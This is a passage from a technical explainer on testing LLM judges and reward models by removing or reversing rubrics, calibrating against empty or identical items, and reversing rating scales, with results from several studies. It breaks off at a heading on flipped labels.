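When a prompt no longer states a criterion, though, the judge has to assume one. A judge asked only to rate "usefulness" has to assume some use. Suppose Judge X, the invented judge that followed the scenario closely, assumes a night outdoors whenever the prompt names no scenario. Without a scenario it would give the blanket 7, the knife 6, the watch 1 and the novel 2, the same ratings it gave for the cold night. A tester comparing those two prompts would conclude that Judge X ignores scenarios. Deleting the cash scenario would suggest that it follows them, because the blanket would rise from 2 to 7 and the watch would fall from 7 to 1. An unchanged rating can therefore mean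 that the judge ignored the criterion or that it would have applied the same one anyway. Removal is most informative for criteria that the judge would not assume by itself.

A change in the ratings can also mislead, because removing the rubric shortens the prompt and changes its wording. One control is to replace the rubric with text of similar length that is unrelated to quality, such as a note on how the essays were collected. If the ratings change as much as they did when the rubric was removed, the rubric's content may not be the cause.

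### From a full rubric to no instructions

A tester can remove the instructions in steps:

- The *full rubric* names the criterion, defines it and describes what earns each score.
- The *criterion name* alone, such as "logicality", leaves the judge to supply the definition.
- A *generic prompt* asks for a rating of quality and leaves the judge to choose the criterion as well.
- *Perplexity* replaces the rating altogether, with low perplexity (predictable text) counted as high quality.
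- An *empty or identical item* reverses the procedure. The rubric stays, but the judge gets nothing to rate, or two copies of the same text to compare.

Murugadoss and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with the first four versions. They used eight datasets of machine-written text that people had already rated, including news summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to reasoning problems. Together, the datasets covered 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. The judges saw no reference answers. The researchers sampled 20 responses for each rating and averaged them, so random variation between runs should have had little effect.

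The table shows how well each model's scores correlated with the human ratings, averaged over the criteria.

| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
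| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.054, and adding the definition and score descriptions raised it by another 0.001. The two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained the most from the full rubric, which fits the idea that a strong model already has a usable definition of most criteria. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. Mistral's perplexity matched human ratings slightly better than any rating it gave when asked.

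The full rubric's effect varied by task. On a dataset of reasoning problems, the correlation rose from 0.294 with the generic prompt to 0.392 with the full rubric, and on one set of stories it rose from 0.193 to 0.340. On conversations it barely changed, from 0.421 to 0.426. The full rubric helped most with criteria about engaging the reader, such as surprise and empathy, where a judge's default idea of quality is least likely to be right.

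### Perplexity as a rating

Perplexity did best on the surface of the text. For fluency it correlated with human ratings at 0.430, compared with 0.312 for the full rubric, and for readability at 0.731, compared with 0.341. A grammatical mistake is an improbable token, so it raises perplexity directly. For naturalness, perplexity managed only 0.274 and the full rubric 0.466. (Perplexity is also low for text that the model memorised in training, however good or bad the text is.)

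The study reports a correlation of exactly 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings of harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this may reflect training against harmful output. A very small number of rated examples seems a likelier explanation, since any two points give a correlation of 1 or −1.

These results raise the suspicion that a judge's ratings are partly a measure of familiarity, but they do not establish it. Perplexity and a prompted rating can both match people for different reasons. To check, the tester needs the correlation between the judge's ratings and perplexity, $r_{JP}$, and then has to remove what both share with the human ratings:

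$$r_{JP\cdot H} = \frac{r_{JP} - r_{JH}\,r_{PH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JH}^2)(1-r_{PH}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{JH}$ and $r_{PH}$ are the correlations of the judge's ratings and of perplexity with human ratings. If Mistral's averages of 0.311 and 0.324 came from a single set of items, these two correlations would account for a correlation of about 0.10 between its ratings and its perplexity. A correlation well above that would suggest that Mistral was rating text higher for being familiar.

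### Why a flat correlation proves little

GPT-4 Turbo's 0.468 and 0.469 show that the rubric didn't bring its ratings closer to people's, but they don't prove that the model ignored the rubric. Suppose people rate four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4. A judge rates them 2, 1, 3 and 4 with the rubric, and 1, 2, 4 and 3 without it. Both sets correlate with the human ratings at 0.8, although removing the rubric changed every rating.

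If two sets of ratings each correlate with people's ratings at $r$, the correlation between the two sets can be anywhere from $2r^2-1$ to 1, a range that widens as $r$ falls. The lower limit is 0.28 at $r = 0.8$ and −0.56 at $r = 0.47$, which is roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level. At that level, the ratings with and without the rubric could be identical or could largely disagree on any one set of items.

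Correlations between the human ratings are another problem. People who find a summary fluent tend to find it coherent too. If their ratings of fluency and coherence correlate at 0.8, a judge that reproduces the fluency ratings perfectly will score 0.8 on coherence without having assessed it. A judge given a generic prompt can therefore score well on many criteria, because overall quality correlates with each of them.

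Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside 25 small models that scored students' English writing. They had a model rewrite good essays to worsen one quality, such as grammar. They took the average difference in a scoring model's internal activity between the good and worsened versions as a "grammar direction", and built similar directions for vocabulary and other criteria. They then pushed the model's activity along one of these directions while it scored a worsened essay. If the models represented these criteria separately, the grammar direction should have had a much larger effect than the vocabulary direction on an essay with damaged grammar. On average, the matching direction's advantage was about 2% of the effect. The result held for the seven models that agreed best with human raters, with correlations of 0.6 or more. None of the 25 models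 had been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not carry over to the models people normally use as judges.

A removal test should therefore compare the judge with itself. The tester rates each item twice with the full rubric and once without it, then calculates

$$\text{removal effect} = \text{average}\,|\text{full} - \text{reduced}| \;-\; \text{average}\,|\text{full} - \text{full again}|$$

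The second term removes the disagreement that would have occurred anyway. A shift common to all the scores still counts towards this total, so the tester should also subtract each version's average rating and repeat the calculation. This shows whether the items moved relative to one another. The tester can check separately whether the movement was an improvement by correlating the model's ratings with people's.

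### Later tests of rubric detail

Some later studies found that removing parts of the prompt had a larger effect than Murugadoss and colleagues had found. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used a benchmark with detailed, hand-written criteria. They removed the criteria, the reference answer, or both, and measured how well the model's ratings correlated with human scores.

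| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's performance by 0.075, and removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, compared with the drop of about 0.10 expected if the two contributed separately. For Llama, too, the combined drop was about twice the sum of the separate drops. This is probably because each part can stand in for the other, since a reference answer shows what the criteria require and the criteria describe a good answer. Someone who removes only one part at a time will therefore underestimate how much the judge relies on the prompt. Testing every combination, as in the table, avoids this.

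Some parts of a rubric matter more than others. When Yamauchi and colleagues kept only the descriptions of the lowest and highest scores, the correlation was at least as high as with all five descriptions. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) found that three of four models scored essays about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with the detailed one, while the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, became less accurate as the detail increased.

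Replacing the whole rubric can also make little difference. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) gave three judges rubrics from different methods and asked them which of two responses people had preferred. The rubrics ranged from about three criteria to more than twenty, yet average accuracy stayed between about 65% and 69%. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the version of their own rubric that they had tuned to human preferences did worse than no rubric. People's preferences between chatbot answers are close to the generic idea of quality that a judge already has, so a rubric has little to add in this setting.

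Legal grading rules are harder to guess. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) withheld information from three language models grading essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement among the models (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.77 with the full prompt, 0.57 without the grading rules and 0.47 without the model answer. Removing the rules raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average score by 0.87 points, and removing the model answer changed one score by 3.5. The models clearly used both documents. Even without the model answer, they agreed more than human examiners who had both documents (0.36), perhaps because the models had similar training.

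Agreement between runs of a single judge is much less informative. *The Limits of Goal-Setting Theory in LLM-Driven Assessment* (Kumar, 2025) had ChatGPT grade 29 student submissions six times under each of four prompts. Agreement between runs, measured on a similar scale, was 0.822 with neither a rubric nor a model solution, 0.825 with only the rubric, and 0.748 with only the model solution. The rubric seems to have made no difference to consistency, but it may still have changed the grades.

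Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, give the clearest case of ratings that moved while human agreement stayed flat. They used five recent models as judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They found the clauses of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Opus rewrite them more clearly. As a control, Opus rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

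On SummEval, the set of rated news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 from a starting value of 0.577, while the control edits had almost no effect. Agreement with the expert raters changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a tester who measured only that would have missed the effect of the new wording. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim set in advance. Han and Kim rewrote rubrics instead of deleting them, so their results do not show how these models would rate with no rubric.

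### Empty items and the judge's lean

Even a judge that follows its rubric may favour certain scores, such as 4 out of 5. A tester can measure this bias by removing the item to be rated and keeping the rest of the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, calling it contextual calibration. The paper tested GPT-3 on classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, with a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training data.

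Their correction first replaced the review with a meaningless string such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give the two labels equal probability for this input, so any difference shows the combined bias of the prompt and the model. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the meaningless string and chose the label with the larger result. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

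For a judge that gives scores $s$, the same correction is

$$q(s) \propto \frac{p(s \mid \text{prompt, item})}{p(s \mid \text{prompt, placeholder})}$$

where $q(s)$ is the corrected probability and the symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction of the baseline. Here is an invented judge that leans towards 4.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
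|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with a placeholder | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability with a real essay | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probability | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Before the correction, 4 is the most likely score for the essay. But the judge is less likely to give a 4 with the essay in the prompt than without it, and twice as likely to give a 3. After the correction, 3 is the most likely score, and the average drops from 3.4 to about 2.8.

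The correction suits labels such as positive and negative better than quality scores, because an empty review is neither positive nor negative, but an empty essay does deserve the lowest score. A judge that gives an empty essay a 1 with a probability of 0.97 is marking it correctly. Dividing the probability of a 1 by 0.97, and the probabilities of the other scores by tiny numbers, would push every real essay's score upwards. A neutral placeholder helps only if the judge doesn't treat it as a bad essay. The tester can instead average the judge's probabilities over a large, varied set of real items, although that average also reflects whatever quality the items share.

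A simpler version subtracts the placeholder's score from every item's score. This can correct for a lenient prompt, but it can't change the order of the items under that prompt, so it can't show whether the judge uses the criterion to rank them.

### Identical items

For judges that compare two texts, the equivalent of an empty item is a pair of identical texts, for which the right answer is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) count how often a judge prefers one of the two instead. Dark current is the small reading a light sensor gives even in darkness.

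In a first experiment, three open models declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. When both texts were empty or contained only spaces, Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner all 80 times. Pooling the three kinds of pair would give Llama a false-preference rate of 67%, but all of its false preferences came from inputs that a well-built system would reject before judging.

An identical-item test can miss a bias that swapping the order reveals, as it did with Llama. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and they showed the model each pair in both orders. Llama chose a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Its baseline on identical ordinary texts was zero, so subtracting that baseline would not have corrected the bias.

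A judge can also pass a null test by declaring everything a tie, so Usami and colleagues paired each null test with a test of whether the judge could choose the better of two different answers. On 102 tasks from the benchmark RewardBench 2, two Qwen models never preferred one identical copy to the other, under either a neutral or a strict instruction. But Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral instruction and only 58.8% with the strict one. The newer Qwen3.6-35B dropped from 87.3% to 79.4%. In the earlier experiment, the strict instruction also made Qwen2.5-32B less able to detect small differences in quality, and most of the extra misses were ties. The instruction affected the judge's behaviour in each case, but the null test alone would have shown no difference between the two prompts.

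### The part of a reward that ignores the request

Reward models, the trained scorers used in reinforcement learning, usually have no written criterion to delete. They score a response to a user's request, so a tester can remove the request instead. A reward model that hardly uses the request will give high scores to the same kinds of response whatever the user asked for.

The usual training method makes this possible. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to request $x$. Training treats the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

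$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Most pairs of responses appear with only one request, so the reward model can often widen the gap by learning features of the responses alone, such as length. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the requests with random others from the same data and recalculated the gaps for one reward model. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. The test is a harsh one, since both responses are usually off topic for a random request and the better-written one may still deserve to win.

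Mao and colleagues then split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{related}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The prompt-free part, $r_{\text{free}}$, depends on the response alone. In the terms of a crossed design it resembles an item effect, and the prompt-related part contains the interaction. Because training uses only the gaps between responses, they estimate the prompt-free gap, $\Delta_{\text{free}}$, as the number that satisfies

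$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \; \sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the whole gap between the two responses under request $x$. The average gives more weight to requests that were more likely to produce both responses. Once the prompt-free gap has been subtracted, neither response has an overall advantage across requests.

Suppose the gap between two responses is 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely requests. The prompt-free gap is 1, and subtracting it leaves prompt-related gaps of 2, 0 and −2. In this case the prompt-free gap equals the average, but an extreme gap affects it less than it affects the average. With gaps of 9, 0 and 0, the average is 3 and the prompt-free gap is about 1.1.

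Giving priority in training to pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised accuracy on RewardBench. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether the model uses the request. Mao and colleagues copied some training examples, added an instruction such as "as short as possible" to the request, and reversed the preference to match, so the right choice between the same two responses depended on the request. Ordinary training gave 46.4% on RewardBench with the reversed examples and 52.0% without them. The new method gave 51.6% with them. The split assumes that the two parts simply add up, which may not be true, so Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

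Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, approach the problem from the response. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the request from the response, on the principle that a response which addresses the request should contain enough information to recover it. The reconstruction error is

$$s(x,y) = \lVert \hat{x}(y) - x \rVert^2$$

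where $\hat{x}(y)$ is the decoder's guess and $x$ here stands for the representation of the request. Adding this error to the training loss has the effect of replacing the reward $r$ with $r - k\,s$, where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder preferred original responses to versions rewritten only in style 87.7% of the time, but it was close to chance at telling the responses that people chose from the ones they rejected. Staying on the subject of the request is evidently not the same as answering it well.

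In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) replaced each request with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." They tested reward models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For the two Claude models, more than half of the variation in scores lay between groups of responses to different requests, and removing the requests changed that share by less than 0.06. But across the scorers, the correlation between the groups' average scores and their average human ratings was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the requests and between −0.03 and 0.15 without them. The scores were still clustered by request, probably because responses to the same request resemble one another, but they no longer reflected which groups people found more helpful.

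The same study shows that subtracting a baseline can make scores worse at selecting helpful responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated extra responses to each request, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the scores of the real responses. This didn't change the order of the responses to any one request, but it did change which responses were in the top-scoring 30% overall. The average helpfulness of that top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of the main reward models. It fell by 0.10 for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku. Some requests had received better responses than others, and the subtraction removed much of that real difference from the scores.

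## Reversing the criterion or the scale

When a tester removes a criterion, the judge may still apply it by default, so an unchanged rating doesn't show whether the judge was following the prompt. Reversing the criterion avoids this problem because few judges would rate how *useless* an object is on a freezing night unless told to. The tester also knows beforehand which way each rating should move.

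For the cold night, the invented Judge X rated the blanket 7, the knife 6, the watch 1 and the novel 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 10, exactly opposite ratings would be 11 minus each of these, or 4, 5, 10 and 9, and their correlation with the original ratings would be −1. The correlation would be 1 for a judge that repeats its first ratings despite the reversal, and near 0 for one that is merely confused by the new wording. A removal test would count both the confused judge and one that followed the reversal as having changed their ratings.

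Noise keeps a real judge's ratings under the original and reversed prompts from correlating at exactly −1. If two runs of the original prompt correlate at only 0.9, a tester can expect a correlation of about −0.9 at best between the original and reversed prompts.

### Building a true opposite

For pass-or-fail criteria, every item should meet exactly one of the original and reversed versions. Replacing a word with its opposite often doesn't achieve this. For example, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives a wrong dose".

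Criteria with several parts are the easiest to reverse incorrectly. Suppose a rubric requires a medical answer to name a standard drug *and* a correct starting dose. An answer meets the true opposite if it lacks either one. A careless reversal would require a non-standard drug and a wrong dose, so an answer with a standard drug and a wrong dose would fail both the original criterion and the reversed one.

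Rating scales raise a similar problem. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) distinguish qualities that run between two poles, such as negative to positive sentiment, from qualities that run from absent to strong, such as toxicity. The reverse of a toxicity scale is "free of toxicity", not "friendly", because a bland comment deserves a top score for being free of toxicity but a middling one for friendliness.

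To check a reversed criterion, the tester can have people apply both versions to a sample of items. If a share $b$ of the items meets both versions and a share $n$ meets neither, a perfect judge changes its verdict on only

$$1 - b - n$$

of them. With 30 answers in 100 meeting neither version, a judge that flips 60% of its verdicts is close to the maximum of 70%. It is cleaner still to drop those 30 answers.

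Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, checked in more detail whether reworded safety policies kept their meaning. Three annotators compared each pair of policies on six points, including scope, exceptions and how much risk counts as a violation. The same list would also work for checking a reversal, where the direction should change but the scope and exceptions should not.

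Models can also contradict themselves when a question is negated. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models which answers to a maths question were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. For one question with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, GPT-4 rightly picked 9 as the correct answer, then listed 9, 10 and 11 as the incorrect ones. Ahn and Yin compared the options a model called correct with those it left off its incorrect list, scoring the mismatch from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. GPT-4 averaged 0.40, and five open models averaged between 0.60 and 0.80. GPT-4's mismatch fell when the prompt included a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are the ones other than the correct ones. These models are old, but the problem persists. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of judges rating Korean customer-support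 conversations, describes a model that found the relevant behaviour in the conversation but then applied a negated rule the wrong way round.

So it is better to state the reversed criterion without a negation where possible ("leaves out the dose"). A useful control is to reword the *original* criterion with a negation, such as "does not leave out the dose". The correct verdict stays the same, so any change in the judge's verdict comes from the wording.

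### Reversed rubrics and reversed answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports three experiments on rubrics, all with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. Most of the data came from the medical benchmark HealthBench, where each conversation has its own criteria. The judge decided whether responses from four other models met each criterion.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the rubric, without the conversation or the response. They measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on passes and its accuracy on fails, which is 0.5 for a classifier that always predicts the same verdict. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Plain accuracy would be misleading. On the responses from Google's Gemma, the classifier's plain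 accuracy was 82.6%, but always predicting the more common verdict would have scored 89.4%.

The result is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If most responses omit the starting dose, a perfect judge will fail most of them on a criterion that requires it, and a classifier can learn to expect a fail whenever a rubric mentions doses. In a crossed design this would be a prompt effect. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts could show whether the judge adds anything of its own. If the classifier predicted those verdicts equally well, it would only be learning from the rubric text which criteria are hard.

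The researchers acknowledge this explanation, so they then reversed the rubrics. They took 1,000 conversations with responses from Gemma and Llama, and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write a reversed version of one rubric for each. They checked the pairs by hand, and the judge then assessed each response under both versions.

| | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
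| Passed both versions | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Failed both versions | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

In almost all the unchanged verdicts, the judge failed the response under both versions of the criterion. Some of these verdicts may be correct, since a vague response can fail both versions when they aren't exact opposites. The paper does not report how many responses could have met neither version, so the flip rate a perfect judge would have reached is unknown.

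The table also allows a test for halo, since a judge that favored certain responses whatever the rubric required would tend to pass the same ones under both versions. Of the 168 changed verdicts for Gemma, 125 went in one direction and 43 in the other. Another 8 responses passed both times, so the judge passed 133 responses under one version and 51 under the other. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, about 133 × 51 / 1,000, or 7, would have passed both, which is close to the actual 8. For Llama, the expected number is 29 and the actual number is 31. The table shows no sign that the judge favored the same responses under both rubrics, but it does show that the judge failed nearly everything.

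The third experiment makes the low flip rates even harder to interpret. The researchers kept the rubric and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge passed the good response and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in the other 44.4%.

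By these counts, the judge passed 59% of the responses written to satisfy the rubric and 40% of those written to violate it, so it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge that misses so many changes in the response will also miss changes in the rubric, and neither failure has to come from reliance on prior knowledge. Some of the responses Mistral-7B wrote may also not have satisfied or violated the rubric as intended. The judge ran at a temperature of 1.0 with no repeats, so some of the changed verdicts, including those in the wrong direction, may be random. The paper rules out limited model capacity as an explanation without having tested a stronger judge.

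A tester can avoid this ambiguity by crossing the two reversals. Each rubric then has a good response, which meets the original criterion, and a bad one, which meets the reversed criterion. The judge assesses both responses under both versions. Write $p$ for the share of responses that the judge passes in each cell:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{\text{good, original}} - p_{\text{bad, original}}) + (p_{\text{bad, reversed}} - p_{\text{good, reversed}})\big]$$

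A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that fails everything, or uses only the response or only the rubric, scores 0. The first bracket measures how well the judge does before any reversal. For Qwen2.5-7B it would be about 0.59 − 0.40, or 0.2, so even if the judge handled reversed rubrics as well as the originals, it would score only 0.2. A low score is evidence of attachment to the original criterion only if the first bracket is high and the second is not.

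### Newer judges and other ways to change the criterion

Weng and colleagues tested more recent judges with a milder change than a reversal. They had each judge assess records of AI agents at work under a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. Moving from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, the right direction for a looser policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed at most 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again.

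In Weng and colleagues' results, the smallest effect of a real change is more than three times the largest excess from rewording. This seems to contradict their conclusion that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The judges, which included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, clearly used the policy. However, a lenient policy only requires them to shift their ratings together towards "safe", not to rank the records differently, so this test can't replace a reversal.

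A rubric can also be changed to reverse the winner of a comparison without using negation. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar wrote pairs of short biographies of the same person that differed in one fact. For the author Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography listed happiness as a field of work and the other listed management. The original rubric awarded more points for one fact and the changed rubric awarded more for the other, so a model that follows the rubric should switch its choice. Two paraphrases of the original rubric served as controls. Both biographies were true, so a preference for the truer answer can't explain the model's choice.

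Qwen2.5-14B chose the right biography under the original rubric in 78% of 600 sets. Among those successes, it also chose correctly under the changed rubric 74% of the time and under both paraphrases 90% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B managed 73%, 43% and 78%. Both models therefore coped better with new wording than with a new meaning, which is the pattern to expect from a judge that sticks to its first choice. (On an easier task where the prompt supplied an answer key, both models almost always followed the key when it changed.)

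But the order of the biographies often caused these failures. When Uyar examined 50 of Qwen's failures by hand, 34 came from order effects and only 15 from failing to apply the criterion. Llama changed its choice in 94% of cases when the order changed. A stricter instruction to follow the rubric made this worse, and Llama then picked the first biography 99.4% of the time. A tester who showed each pair in only one order could have mistaken this order effect for a failure to apply the criterion.

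### Scales where 1 means excellent

A tester can also keep the criterion and reverse only the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven judges on five sets of rated texts. In one prompt 5 meant excellent, and in the other 1 did. Nothing else in the prompt changed. To compare the two, they converted each reversed score $s^{r}$ back to the usual direction:

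$$\tilde{s}^{\,r} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^{r}$$

Subtracting a score on a reversed 1-to-5 scale from 6 converts it to the normal scale. A judge that finds a summary excellent should give it 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5. A judge that always treats high numbers as good might give 5 both times, and the second 5 would convert to 1.

To allow for noise, Kim and colleagues also ran the normal prompt a second time and calculated a deficit:

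$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

$A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of items that get the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that get the same score in the normal run and the converted reversed run. The table shows results for five of the judges on SummEval's news summaries.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
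| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.08 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.03 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have similar agreement after reversal, at 0.808 and 0.819, but the reversal affected Gemma much more. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, with agreement of 0.977, so its drop was 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169. gpt-5.4 was less consistent to begin with and dropped by only about 0.04. gpt-oss-120B looks worse than Gemma if judged only by agreement after reversal, but its drop was less than half as large.

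Across the seven judges and five datasets, 30 of the 35 deficits were above 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter in practice. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five datasets. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance.

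These deficits do not mean that the judges ignored the new scale. A judge that gave the same number in both directions would agree with itself only on the items it scored 3, because 3 is the only score that means the same thing when the scale is reversed. To reach agreement of 0.8, it would have to give a 3 to 80% of the items. Exact agreement also treats a slip from 5 to 4 the same as a complete inversion from 5 to 1. Reporting how many items kept the same raw number would help, since those are the clearest cases of a judge overlooking the reversed labels.

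Repeat agreement should ideally be measured on both the normal and the reversed scale. For gpt-4o-mini, two normal runs agreed on 90.2% of a subset of scores and two reversed runs agreed on 86.6%, so the judge was slightly noisier on the reversed scale. Using the average of these two figures as the baseline lowered the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points.

### What number conventions can and can't reveal

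Scale reversal tests how much a judge's ratings depend on the convention that high numbers are good. That convention is prior knowledge about numbers, so a large deficit doesn't show that the judge relied on something it already knew about the essay. A small deficit isn't evidence that the judge follows the criterion either. A judge that ignores the criterion and rates every essay by general impression will have a deficit of zero if it reads the scale labels correctly, because it will give an essay that makes a good impression a 5 on one scale and a 1 on the other.

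People's ratings also depend on how a scale is numbered. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at each end were the same. Respondents seemed to take negative numbers to mean the presence of something bad, and a 0 at the bottom of the scale to mean the absence of something good.

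Language models also react to such details. Jo and colleagues changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, and grouped the scores into three broad categories (such as negative, neutral and positive). A single change moved about 20% of texts into another category, and a detailed rubric did not help. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, without changing what any number meant, altered 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one dataset. Both figures include changes that would have occurred in a repeat run anyway, so they overstate the effect of the scale. Still, if a test reverses a scale and reorders the descriptions in the same step, some of the changes in scores may come from the order alone.

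### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each item in both directions, converting the reversed score back to the normal scale, and averaging the two. This removes a constant bias toward high numbers. Suppose that without this bias a judge would score an item $q$ on a scale from 1 to 5, but it adds $b$ to every number it gives. Its normal score is $q + b$. Its reversed score is $6 - q + b$, which converts to $q - b$. The average of the two is $q$.

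Averaging does not help when the judge does not respond to the reversal and gives the same number $s$ both times. The second score then converts to $6 - s$, so the average is 3 for every item and any information in the first score is lost.

In practice, averaging helped slightly. On the two datasets with human ratings, it brought the scores closer to people's in 13 of 14 cases, though usually by very little. For Gemma on SummEval, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three datasets where the judge picked the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

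However, averaging any two runs reduces noise and breaks ties, so Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open judges on five datasets. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, Gemma's mixed average scored 2.8 percentage points higher than its average of two normal runs but only 0.2 points higher than its average of two reversed runs. The reversed scale seems to have worked at least as well for Gemma as the normal one on that dataset. With the mixed average, the tester doesn't have to choose a direction, but the evidence does not show that it is more accurate than using the better direction twice.

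### Flipped labels

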